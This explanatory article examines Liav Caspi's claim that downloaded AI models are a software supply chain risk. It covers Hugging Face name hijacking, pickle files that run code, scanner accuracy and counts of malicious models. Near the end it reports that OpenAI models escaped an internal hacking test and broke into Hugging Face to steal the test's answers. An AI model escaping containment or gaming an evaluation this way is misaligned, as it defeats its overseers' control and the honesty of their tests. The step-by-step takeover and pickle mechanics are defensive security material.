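# Liav Caspi on AI models as a software supply chain risk

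## Who Liav Caspi is and why he calls AI models a supply chain risk

Liav Caspi is a security engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Legit Security, which sells tools for securing how organizations build software. Since 2023 he has argued that AI models from public sites such as Hugging Face are a new part of the software supply chain, meaning everything outside a program's own code that goes into building and delivering it. Organizations already check the code libraries they take from strangers, or at least know they should, and Caspi wants them to check models too, and more closely.

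He began his career in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, where he worked as an engineer, team lead and project manager, according to his profile at SANS, a security training organization. At Argus Cyber Security he then worked on securing software for cars. After that he joined an early-stage startup, which the code-scanning company Checkmarx later bought, and at Checkmarx he led the architecture and product management of its tool for software composition analysis. (In Legit Security's *AI is changing software development. Security must lead*, the company credits Caspi and its other founders, Roni Fuchs and Lior Barak, with having created that startup, not joined it.)

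A composition analysis tool lists the open-source components in a program and checks them against records of known flaws. Someone who builds such a tool gets used to seeing software as largely other people's work, which developers fetch by name from public registries and seldom read. Developers get AI models in much the same way. Caspi himself does not connect his old job to his later argument. He told the trade site CIO Influence that he took away from Checkmarx a frustration with security tools that could not keep pace with modern development. But his company's work reflects the same view of software. In 2023, Legit's researchers showed that an outsider could take over the abandoned name of a Hugging Face account, an attack they named AIJacking. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face* describes it as a variant of RepoJacking, an attack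 already known from sites that host ordinary code.

### What it means to depend on a model

Few companies write their software from scratch. A team that needs to encrypt a file or draw a chart will usually use a library that someone else has published. That library becomes a dependency, which means the program needs it to work, and it often has dependencies of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Software Supply Chain* also counts third-party tools, services and any other artifact a company uses among these inputs, whether public or from a private vendor.

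A compromise at one link in a supply chain can spread to everyone further down, often without anyone noticing. WiredGov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) recounts how, in 2025, the attackers behind an incident called Shai-Hulud tampered with a handful of widely used packages on a public code registry. Routine updates then carried the malicious code into thousands of other projects. Those projects didn't have to make any unusual mistake to be affected.

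An AI model consists of an architecture, which specifies a series of calculations, and weights, the numbers learned in training that determine their results. A large model can have many billions of weights, and training one from scratch costs far more than most companies would spend, so developers commonly start from a model someone else has trained. They find it on a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models and the datasets used to train them. The most popular hub is Hugging Face. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a model on Hugging Face as a repository (a folder with a recorded history of changes) that holds configuration files, weights, code and instructions.

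To use such a model, a developer typically writes a line of code containing its name, which consists of the publisher's account and the model's own title. When the program runs, a software library does the rest:

1. It contacts Hugging Face and looks up whatever repository the name points to at that moment.
2. It downloads the files, taking the latest revision unless the developer has asked for a particular one.
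3. It reads the configuration, builds the architecture in the computer's memory and fills in the weights.

From then on, the program can pass text or images to the model and use its output. This is as convenient as using a code library and requires the same trust. The model's name may now point to a stranger's repository, and some model files can run code on the machine that opens them.

People also continually turn base models into new ones, forming what Chen, Song and colleagues call a "model supply chain" in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. A developer may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), quantize it (store its weights with less precision, to save memory) or merge it with others. Anyone who downloads the result therefore relies on everyone who handled the earlier models, much as the user of a library relies on that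 library's own dependencies. The researchers consider this chain important for managing risk but poorly characterized at scale.

Many AI products don't involve downloading a model. A company that sends its customers' questions to a model run by OpenAI or Anthropic depends on that model but never holds the weights, so it has no file to inspect. It has to trust the provider, as it would any outside service. Caspi often uses "AI" to refer to both downloaded and hosted models, which matters when assessing his evidence.

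### The argument and what supports it

Caspi's published remarks do not set out his case in one place. Put together from a press release, a signed blog post and an interview, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly every organization uses AI models in the software it releases, and the use of third-party models is growing fast (May 2024).
2. Developers are already putting malicious models into their projects by mistake (August 2024).
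3. Most organizations have adopted AI faster than they have learned to secure it (August 2024).
4. AI is therefore a supply chain, and organizations should treat it with the rigor they apply to the rest of their software (the interview, probably 2025).

Of his three premises, Caspi cites an outside figure only for the claim that security is lagging. In his August 7, 2024 post for Legit Security, he refers to an IBM survey of technology leaders, which found that only 24% of new AI projects had a security component. This is decent support for a general lag but weaker support for any claim about models from a hub, since a project could lack a security component without using a downloaded model, or have one and never check where its model came from.

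Caspi writes that developers are "mistakenly leveraging malicious AI models" but gives no count and names no case. His next sentence cites AIJacking as an example of the bugs and vulnerabilities that AI models contain, but the weakness was in how Hugging Face handled old names, not in any model. Legit's own researchers carried out the takeover, which proved that an attacker could do it but not that an attacker had fooled any developer. Caspi also writes that Legit discovered the weakness "earlier this year", though the study had been public since October 2023, when Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) reprinted it.

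In the same post he adds that commercial AI is not safe either, citing a ChatGPT vulnerability that, by his account, could have let attackers obtain customers' secret keys and passwords. This example extends his argument to AI suppliers in general, but it has little bearing on the risk a developer takes by loading a file from a stranger.

In Legit Security's 2024 announcement of a feature for detecting risky models, Caspi says that nearly every organization "uses models within the software they release", but he gives no source. The closest he comes is a survey he cited a year later in Legit Security's *Announcing New Legit ASPM AI Capabilities*. Legit had questioned more than 400 security professionals and software developers, and 96% used generative AI to build or deliver applications. That figure would include a programmer who asks a chatbot for help with a function, even if the finished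 program contained no model. Caspi also remarked in August 2024 that nearly all of Legit's enterprise customers had embraced AI, but that too could include companies that only use AI for programming help, and a security company's customers are not a random sample. His claim therefore remains an assertion. His argument doesn't depend much on it, because a company that ships one downloaded model has the problem he describes, however many others do the same.

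Caspi states his conclusion most briefly in the CIO Influence interview: "AI is your next supply chain. Treat it with the same rigor." The published interview is undated. In it, Caspi talks about Legit's MCP server, which lets AI coding tools draw on Legit's security findings and which Legit Security (2025) called "recently announced" on July 29, 2025. He does not mention VibeGuard, the product for securing coding agents that the company launched on November 12 and that dominated his later statements. The interview therefore most likely took place between those two dates, perhaps around September 2025.

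Elsewhere in the interview he goes further than "the same rigor", advising developers to treat AI components like any other software dependency, "but with higher scrutiny". The second phrase seems closer to what he means, because he gives a reason for it. With a model, he says, one has to ask how it was trained, where it runs and what data it touches, as well as what it produces. He also warns that AI becomes a liability when it is "a black box".

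If models deserve extra scrutiny because they are opaque, some of the scrutiny that works on libraries will not work on them. A reviewer can read a library's source code, find the faulty line and install a corrected version. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a harmful behavior learned in training may not be located in any one place. The comparison with libraries gives good grounds for asking who published a model, which version a program loads and whether the file can run code, but it helps much less in predicting how the model will behave. Caspi comes nearest to this problem in the August 2024 post, where he calls it critical to understand the provenance of models, meaning who made them, from what, and how. He welcomes a plan by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group founded by Google, to extend SLSA, an existing framework for recording how software was built, to cover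 models. Such a record would help a buyer decide whom to trust, but it would not show what the weights do.

The research firm Forrester makes the same comparison. Its *Make No Mistake — Software Is a Supply Chain, And It’s Under Attack* lists AI models alongside open-source dependencies and build tools as components that bring risk.

Caspi has a commercial interest in this argument. Legit sells a product that flags risky models on Hugging Face, and most of his statements about models come from the company's press releases and blog. Others who don't sell the same product also make the argument, so his interest is no reason to dismiss it. But his claims about how common the problem is call for caution, because they help sales most and he gives the least evidence for them.

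### From hijacked models to coding agents

Caspi has written mostly about subjects other than AI models. His Legit Security author page, *Liav Caspi*, lists twelve posts from June 2022 to August 2026, and only two of the titles mention AI. The earliest of the twelve is about the open-source community's role in supply chain security. Others cover software licenses, financial software and the stages of secure development.

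Caspi began discussing models publicly after the AIJacking study. In December 2023 he explained the attack to a reporter for The Information, whose article *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* is one of the few places where he discusses models outside his company's own channels. He was more specific there about how the attack worked and what developers could do about it than in most of what he has published since.

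In 2024 Caspi was concerned with both developers' use of AI and the risks of AI models themselves. In February, when Legit launched a feature for discovering where developers use AI, he spoke of giving security teams "visibility and control" over that use, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *New Legit Security AI discovery capabilities help safeguard software development* (2024). The feature dealt largely with code written by AI assistants. The release on risky models followed in May. In June, in Legit Security's *Don’t Protect Your Software Supply Chain, Defend the Entire Software Factory*, he complained that security professionals think too much about third-party components and too little about the rest of the system that produces software. The essay does not mention AI models, so he probably did not consider them the most urgent new danger in the supply chain. His post on the Coalition for Secure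 AI, published in August, is still his fullest signed statement about models.

By the spring of 2025, Caspi was saying more about using AI to work on code than about the risks of downloaded models. His April post on Legit's new AI features mentions detecting malicious models only in passing and is mostly about using AI to sort and fix security flaws. That same month, at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, Legit announced that its platform could now discover models in a customer's supply chain, but Caspi's remarks in *Legit Security Extends AI Reach of ASPM Platform* (2025) are about AI agents that suggest repairs to code. In July he predicted "a significant rise in AI-developed code". So when he called AI "your next supply chain" a little later, the phrase covered more than downloaded models. In the same interview, he told CIOs that their "pipelines, tools, and AI generators"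 were all open to attack.

With VibeGuard, launched in November 2025, Legit Security (2025) focused on securing code as AI writes it and on controlling coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands with little supervision. VibeGuard also monitors which models those agents use, but this is one of several features. Caspi's statements also shifted toward the risks of AI-generated code. In January 2026, he warned that the vulnerabilities created by AI coding tools would soon become overwhelming, according to *Legit Security AI Tool Uses Threat Feed to Identify Risks to Software*. In April, he said in a company announcement on CIO Influence that "the old world of application security has no chance of keeping pace" with AI-generated code.

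His August 2026 post for Legit Security, *Secure Fast, Not Slow*, describes what the company learned by running VibeGuard on its own engineers, who by then spent most of their day directing agents. The post lists models among the things to keep an inventory of, along with agents, the "skills" that extend what an agent can do, and the MCP connections that link agents to outside tools. The old worry about strangers' components now applies to this different set. Caspi warns, for example, that a password pasted into an agent's session may end up with a third-party plugin that nobody evaluated.

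The post also complicates his earlier advice. Legit had built a control to stop developers from sharing passwords and access tokens with AI tools. The agent sometimes needed these credentials to do its job, so some engineers deleted the control, some complained, and others hid the credentials in less safe places than before. Caspi concluded that hard controls "don't reduce risk, they relocate it", and the company built a safe way to share a credential for a single session. He doesn't say how many engineers responded in each way, and the episode involved passwords, not models. But a developer whose employer blocks a download from Hugging Face can also give up or find a way around the block, and "higher scrutiny" would have to allow for that.

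## How a renamed model can be replaced by an attacker's

AIJacking works because programs ask for models by name, and on Hugging Face a name can change hands. Suppose an account called "oldlab" publishes a model called "translator", and developers put the name "oldlab/translator" in their code. The attack then goes like this:

1. The publisher renames its account to "newlab", so the model becomes "newlab/translator".
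2. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Programs that contain the old name keep working, and their developers have no reason to edit it.
3. An attacker registers a new account under the abandoned name "oldlab" and uploads a model called "translator".
4. A model now exists under the old name again, so Hugging Face stops redirecting requests for it.
5. The next program to request "oldlab/translator" downloads the attacker's files.

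The attacker doesn't have to break into Hugging Face or steal the publisher's password. The redirect from the old name is designed to end when someone creates a new repository under that name. In the forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, the user patrickramos had renamed a repository and created a new one under the original name, but the old address still redirected to the renamed repository. The reply, evidently from Hugging Face, attributed this to the browser's cache and mentioned a change that should fix it permanently. Ending the redirect is sensible when the same person owns both repositories, but dangerous when a stranger owns the new one.

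Old model names can stay in code for a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that use downloaded models. The projects added, removed or replaced a model in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing the old ones. A developer who rarely edits a model's name is unlikely to notice that its publisher has moved.

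### What Legit tested and found

Researchers at Legit Security first tried the attack on their own account. They renamed it from "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account" and saw that Hugging Face redirected requests. They then used a second account and found that the old name was available.

To find real accounts with the same weakness, the researchers needed a list of names that publishers had given up. Hugging Face has no public archive of its projects' history, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They took copies of Hugging Face's model listings from several dates, extracted the names and requested each model on the live site. When a request was redirected, they checked that the account's name had changed.

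Legit found "tens of accounts" this way that it considered vulnerable. The true number could be higher, since the Wayback Machine had not saved every page. It could also be lower, because Legit does not describe trying to register each old name, and Hugging Face may already have blocked some.

Legit's researchers registered the name "sberbank-ai" after the account that had used it became "ai-forever". The models under "ai-forever" had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

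### How many people were at risk

It is hard to estimate the number of people from 250,000 downloads. A server that starts with an empty disk each time it builds a program may download the same model every day, so one developer can account for hundreds of downloads. But a company can also download a model once and build it into a product with a million users.

The total also doesn't show how many programs were still using the old name. Hugging Face keeps a model's download count when a publisher renames that single model, according to a forum answer in *How to change your username* that cites the company's documentation. If the same holds when a whole account changes its name, the total for "ai-forever" would mix downloads under both names. Only programs that still requested "sberbank-ai" without specifying a fixed revision were exposed to the takeover, and Legit doesn't give a figure for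 those.

Legit wrote in its blog post that the attack could affect "tens of thousands of developers and researchers", but didn't explain the estimate. Caspi spoke to The Information in December 2023. According to its article, he said Legit had proved that "hundreds of thousands of developer apps" relying on the "ai-forever" models could quickly be corrupted. Legit's study doesn't support this claim, since its only numbers of that size are download counts. The article probably misreported downloads as apps, and the mistake may be the reporter's, since the article paraphrases Caspi here.

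### Hugging Face's reply and Caspi's objection

Legit advised Hugging Face to retire old names, as the code-hosting site GitHub does. Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for retiring popular names. But the mechanism had not retired "sberbank-ai", and Hugging Face told Legit that it had added that name to its blocklist by hand because of the report. Legit heard nothing further and did not know whether Hugging Face had changed the mechanism.

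Caspi told The Information that he was worried about less popular models, whose names Hugging Face would have to retire manually, which he didn't think could scale. He seems to be right, since Hugging Face (2026) counts over 3 million open models and 400,000 organizations on its site, far too many for employees to review each name change. But the "ai-forever" case points to a different failure, because the automatic mechanism missed those models even though they were popular. Hugging Face's spokesperson declined to comment to The Information, and the company has not published how popular a model must be before it retires the name.

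According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when an owner changes their username, GitHub permanently retires the combination of the old username and the name of any public repository that people cloned (copied) more than 100 times, or used more than 100 times in GitHub's automation service, in the week before the change. Someone else may still get the old username, but they can't create a repository at the old address. Software can apply such a rule to any number of accounts, which would answer Caspi's objection about scale, though projects below the threshold would remain exposed.

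### Deleted accounts and cloud catalogs

Almost two years after Legit's study, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that the problem also affects deleted Hugging Face accounts. When a publisher deletes its account, the name becomes available again, and anyone who registers it can recreate the publisher's models under their original names.

A program that requests a deleted model gets an error until someone registers the name, which gives the developer a chance to notice. There is no such warning if the publisher transfers its models to another account, perhaps after a merger, and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new owner until an attacker registers the old name, so the program never stops working. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that the lack of downtime makes this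 version of the attack less likely to arouse suspicion.

Unit 42 then looked for abandoned names in the model catalogs of large cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run Hugging Face models on Google's machines, and a green check mark identifies models that Google has verified can run there. Several models still had the check mark even though their publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects back to an attacker and accepts commands. When they deployed the model from Google's catalog, they gained control of the environment it ran in, a separate container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

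The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained whatever permissions the deployed model's endpoint had. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after both tests, and they report no case of a real attacker using the technique.

These results strengthen Caspi's case more than the "ai-forever" downloads do. A customer could choose a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalog, never visit Hugging Face, and still receive a stranger's files. Unit 42 also found abandoned names in thousands of open-source repositories, some of them popular, and in the catalog of Kaggle, Google's data science site.

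Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalog daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and has prevented customers from deploying them. An attacker who registered a deleted publisher's name before the next scan might still avoid detection, because the publisher would appear to exist again.

Unit 42 reports no change by Microsoft or Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* says all three companies were warned but mentions new measures only at Google. Microsoft's platform has since gained a safer way to offer these models, although neither company has presented it as a response to Unit 42. In July 2026, Hugging Face described a collection of its models on Microsoft Foundry whose weights the companies download once from Hugging Face, check and store in Azure. Customers who deploy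 that stored copy are unaffected if the model's name later changes hands.

### Who can take an old name today

Hugging Face still lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts, according to *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), whose data run to December 2025. The paper studies apps hosted on Hugging Face, but an account uses the same name for its apps, models and datasets. Names on the company's blocklist are presumably exceptions.

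Hugging Face has no clear public rule about the old names of renamed accounts. *Repository Settings* explains who may rename a model or move it to another account, but not when a stranger may take the old name. In the 2026 forum thread about usernames, a user who had searched the documentation could not find out whether Hugging Face keeps an organization's old name as a redirect, or for how long. Legit's takeover shows that others could take the names of renamed accounts in 2023, and nothing Hugging Face has published rules this out now.

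Developers therefore can't assume that an old name is safe because its models were popular. The simplest remedy, which Legit recommends, is to find every model name in the code that redirects and replace it with the current one. This fixes existing redirects but leaves the program exposed if the publisher moves again.

### Pinning a model to one revision

Caspi told The Information that developers could guard against AIJacking by referencing a specific version of a model. He also advised them to stop their apps from automatically running third-party code, which on Hugging Face involves a setting called trust_remote_code. Programmers call the first measure pinning. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, it takes one extra argument:

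```python
# Before: downloads the newest files under this name
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("oldlab/translator")

# After: downloads one fixed revision
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "oldlab/translator",
    revision="9b1d7c04e2a85f36c1d0b7e94a6f3852d70ce1ab",
)
```

The long string (invented for this example) identifies a commit, which is a saved state of the repository. Git, which records the repository's changes, calculates this identifier from the files and their history. If an attacker takes over "oldlab" and uploads different files, no commit in the new repository will have that identifier, and the download will fail. An attacker who copied the original repository with its history could make the download succeed, but the program would then receive the original files.

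A developer who requests a specific version by its release label, such as "v1.0.0", may still get different files, because whoever controls the repository can attach the label to them. Red Dot Rocket's *Silent Injection* calls such labels "floating". Only the commit identifier stays fixed. Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a tool that checks Python code for security problems, therefore flags a request for "v1.0.0" as unsafe, just as it flags one with no revision.

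Many developers don't pin the models they use. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) found unpinned models in 72 of 200 open-source systems that use language models (36%). They did not measure how many cases their tool missed, so the real share of systems with unpinned models could be higher. But their count includes models that run on a provider's servers, such as OpenAI's, which an attacker can't replace by registering an old Hugging Face name.

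Pinning also relies on the loading software to apply the revision to every file. In 2026, a vulnerability notice reported that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, failed to do this. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* explains that even if a company specified a revision, vLLM might load code, image-processing components or some of the weights from the repository's default revision. An attacker who controlled the repository could have put malicious files there.

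Even when pinning works, a program with a fixed revision won't receive the publisher's later corrections, so somebody has to look for new revisions, test them and change the identifier. If the publisher deletes the model, the pinned download will fail even without an attack. Unit 42 suggests that organizations with important systems scan and verify a model, then keep their own copy in storage they control. This keeps the program working, but the organization still has to manage updates.

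Pinning does not protect against a model that was malicious from the start. If a developer pins "oldlab/translator" after the takeover, the program will load the attacker's revision every time it starts.

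## How loading a model or dataset can run hostile code

A program pinned to one version of a file opens the same file every time, so its safety depends on what happens when it opens that file. Reading a file usually just copies data into memory, but pickle, for years the standard format for sharing AI models, stores a model as a list of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions to that list.

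### Why opening a pickle file runs code

In a computer's memory, a trained model consists of Python objects that hold its layers, settings and weights. To share the model, the publisher saves these objects to a file (serialization), and the user's program rebuilds them from that file. Pickle, Python's built-in tool for both steps, can handle almost any object because its files contain instructions for rebuilding the object.

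Suppose the publisher of "oldlab/translator" saves the date when training finished, July 1, 2026, along with the weights. In simplified form, the part of the pickle file for the date looks like this:

```
IMPORT  datetime.date     # fetch Python's tool for making dates
PUSH    2026, 7, 1        # set out the year, month and day
CALL                      # run the tool on those numbers
STOP                      # hand the result to the program
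```

A developer's program then loads the file as follows:

1. The program requests "oldlab/translator" and saves the file to disk. None of the instructions have run yet.
2. The program asks PyTorch, the main library for building models, to load the file. PyTorch finds the pickle instructions inside and starts at the top.
3. At IMPORT, Python fetches the tool that the file names.
4. At CALL, Python runs that tool on the numbers from the file.
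5. At STOP, the program receives the finished object and can start using it.

Python runs the date tool only because the file names it, and the pickle format doesn't restrict which tools a file can name. An attacker can name one that passes commands to the operating system. Python will then run the attacker's command with all the permissions of the developer's program, before the program receives the model. The rest of the file can contain a working translator, so the developer may not notice anything wrong.

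*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and opened reverse shells, the type of remote connection that Unit 42 used in its cloud tests. Some other formats can carry code too, though almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle. JFrog (2025), a security company that scans models on Hugging Face, warns that certain TensorFlow files can run code either when a program loads them or when the model makes a prediction.

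Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default imported only tools on a short approved list. The list mostly covers PyTorch's own objects, so the loader would reject even the harmless date above. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15%) contained a model the restricted loader could not open. Developers who want to load such a model have to approve more tools or turn the protection off. The text-processing library Flair turns it off automatically.

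### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file has a header followed by numbers. The header gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and a program uses it to copy the numbers into memory. The file cannot make Python import or run anything. The code that builds the model's architecture must come from elsewhere, usually a library the developer has already installed.

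In May 2024, Legit Security recommended on its blog that companies replace pickle with safetensors. This was good advice, but the post overstated the format's protection when it said that safetensors ensures data "cannot be maliciously manipulated or inadvertently exposed". Anyone with a copy of a safetensors file can change its numbers and save a valid new file. The format does not record who made the file or include a signature that would reveal a change. An attacker who took over an abandoned name could upload altered weights as safetensors, and programs would load them without an error. The format also doesn't encrypt the weights, so it doesn't prevent exposure.

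Converting models to safetensors has also been a weak point. Hugging Face offered a service that converted pickle models, and its bot proposed the new files to the models' owners. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let its researchers impersonate this bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. An attacker could have done the same to propose changes to other people's models. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes HiddenLayer as saying it was also possible to "hijack any models that are submitted through the conversion service". A developer could therefore have received a safetensors file that ran no code but contained an attacker's weights.

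### Code that comes with the weights

Some models need code that isn't in any installed library. Hugging Face's Transformers library supports many architectures, but a publisher with a new design may put Python files for it in the model's repository. Transformers will not run those files unless the developer gives permission:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "oldlab/translator",
    trust_remote_code=True,
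)
```

With this setting, Transformers downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them on the developer's machine. An attacker doesn't need to hide anything in the weights, so safetensors doesn't protect against this. PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't either, because it only checks pickle files.

Caspi told The Information that developers should stop their apps from automatically running third-party code, which still applies after a company stops using pickle. This advice fits his comparison between models and libraries better than most of his other advice, because the publisher's Python files are ordinary source code. A developer who needs the model can review them and then pin the revision. Some models load their code from a separate repository, which the developer has to pin separately.

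### How much pickle remains

Pickle seems to be much less common among new models than older ones. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same download threshold and found them in 9.3% (929 of 10,023) of repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

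These figures don't show that pickle's share fell from 45% to 9% in a year, because Kellas and colleagues included old repositories that were still popular and Qin and colleagues left them out. The two groups also identified pickle files differently. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers seldom replace the models they use, so old models still matter. In early 2025, people were still downloading pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

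Many other repositories contain both formats, because publishers often keep the pickle file after adding a safetensors version. Transformers normally loads the safetensors file when both are present, so the pickle file may not harm most users.

### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with a tool called PickleScan, which reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with lists of safe and dangerous ones. This works well when a file names a function that no legitimate model would need, but badly when legitimate and malicious models use the same function, because the danger then depends on how they use it.

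JFrog examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded in March 2025 that more than 96% were false alarms. Many contained a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Image-recognition models use it routinely, but an attacker can also use it to reach something dangerous. JFrog was announcing its own scanner at the time, so it had a reason to stress other scanners' faults.

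Qin and colleagues, most of them university researchers in Canada, also found many false alarms. Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 of the pickle files in their sample "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers judged all 21 "unsafe" files to be benign. They ran PickleScan themselves on 706 benign files, made up of those 21 and 685 for which Hugging Face had no scan result. It wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25%, though these files weren't typical.

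JFrog's 96% is the share of alarms that were wrong, while Qin and colleagues' 25% is the share of harmless files that set off an alarm, so both can be true of the same scanner. Suppose a hub has 10,000 harmless models and 10 malicious ones, and a scanner flags all the malicious models and a quarter of the harmless ones. It raises 2,510 alarms, and 2,500 of them (99.6%) are wrong. When malicious models are this rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms, and developers learn to ignore them.

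Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog found a model that Hugging Face had marked safe even though it fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. Qin and colleagues found a way to disguise a pickle file's imports that existing scanners could not track. Their scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions in order and then evaluates how the file uses each tool. On a test set of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. The team also built the test set, so DITTO may do worse against attacks they did not anticipate.

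Hugging Face supplemented its own scanning with Protect AI's scanner in October 2024 and JFrog's in March 2025. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced that Hugging Face now displayed its results too. But a warning on a web page doesn't help a developer whose program downloads the model automatically. In early 2024, such a program got no warning, according to Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*. According to Legit's May 2024 post, Hugging Face also did not remove models when it detected malicious files in them.

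### How many malicious models there are

Legit's post supports its warning about malicious models by citing research that JFrog published in JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog had found roughly 100 such models. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) notes that it looked only at PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras models and excluded false positives. Other counts are far higher:

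| Source and date | What it scanned | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, January 2024 | More than 400,000 models | Models able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 |
| JFrog, February 2024 | PyTorch and Keras models | Models with malicious functions | About 100 |
| Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | Models with "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues | 51,700 |
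| JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) | Models on Hugging Face | Models with live malicious payloads | 495 |

JFrog counted models that do something harmful, such as stealing passwords, while Protect AI counted models that can run code, whether or not the code is harmful. Protect AI's April 2025 post says its scanner treats such code as unsafe "regardless of intent". The rule is reasonable for a company that wants to block anything doubtful, but it makes the total useless as a count of attacks. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* nevertheless reported that all 3,354 models from the January 2024 scan had "malicious code".

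Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those 3,354 models as unsafe. Many of them may have been harmless, so this doesn't mean Hugging Face missed 40% of attacks. At the time, Hugging Face's pickle scanner did not check several other formats that Protect AI covered. Some of the models look like tests. Protect AI complained that Hugging Face had failed to detect two models whose names included "testfirst" and "evil_test". But another model Protect AI examined contacted an outside server, downloaded a program and ran it, which is hard to explain innocently.

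The increase from 3,354 to 51,700 doesn't measure growth in attacks either, because Protect AI scanned many more models in 2025 and its scanner could recognize more formats and more kinds of problem. JFrog's two counts are more comparable, and the rise from about 100 to 495 is some evidence that there are more malicious models. But Hugging Face also grew quickly over the same period, adding 1.4 million models in 2025 alone, so the share of models that are malicious may not have risen.

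None of these counts shows how many people loaded a malicious model, which is the number that matters most for Caspi's claim that developers are already using malicious models by mistake. A malicious model on Hugging Face that nobody has downloaded doesn't support that claim.

### Whether code packages are the bigger danger

Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says that most supply chain incidents still involve developers' everyday work and public code packages. In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, a 2026 interview with Help Net Security, he says that manipulated model weights exist mainly in research and conference demonstrations. Lee gives no figures, and his company sells what he recommends, which is dividing up networks to contain attacks.

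JFrog's numbers support him on code packages. In 2025, it counted 171,592 malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, or about 350 for every malicious model in its report. Three large campaigns accounted for much of this, and people downloaded the compromised packages more than two million times. npm also accounted for a third of the requests on JFrog's platform, while Hugging Face's share rounded to zero, so attackers can reach many more developers through npm. But requests for Hugging Face models grew nearly thirteenfold during the year, which gives attackers more reason to try models.

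Lee's remark about weights doesn't cover the attacks in this section. A pickle file that steals passwords can contain weights that nobody has tampered with, and JFrog's 495 models show that people upload such files in practice, not only in research papers. Lee himself calls it dangerous to assume that the newer threats will stay theoretical. He also describes an attack similar to AIJacking. Attackers register package names that AI coding tools have invented, then wait for a developer or an AI agent to install the packages.

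For most companies, then, code packages probably deserve attention first. That is compatible with Caspi's argument, since he wants companies to check both.

### The malicious dataset at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face's internal systems by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes datasets automatically, so the attack didn't require a developer to load anything. It was an attack on an ML pipeline, the automated steps that fetch and prepare data or models.

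Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the dataset had exploited two ways of running code on a processing machine. The company corrected this on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), only one of the two flaws, in how the system handled a dataset's configuration, let the attacker run code. The other only let the attacker read files on the machine, but those files included passwords and access tokens.

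From there, the attacker collected more credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters (groups of connected servers). Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. It found that the attacker had read five customer datasets and some search query records, but had not altered any public models or datasets. Developers who downloaded models that month were therefore not at risk from this breach.

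Hugging Face could tell from the start that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had escaped from the test environment and, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, had broken in to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI first named both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the unreleased model, built only for internal research, was mainly responsible.

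## Checking a model as one would a third-party dependency

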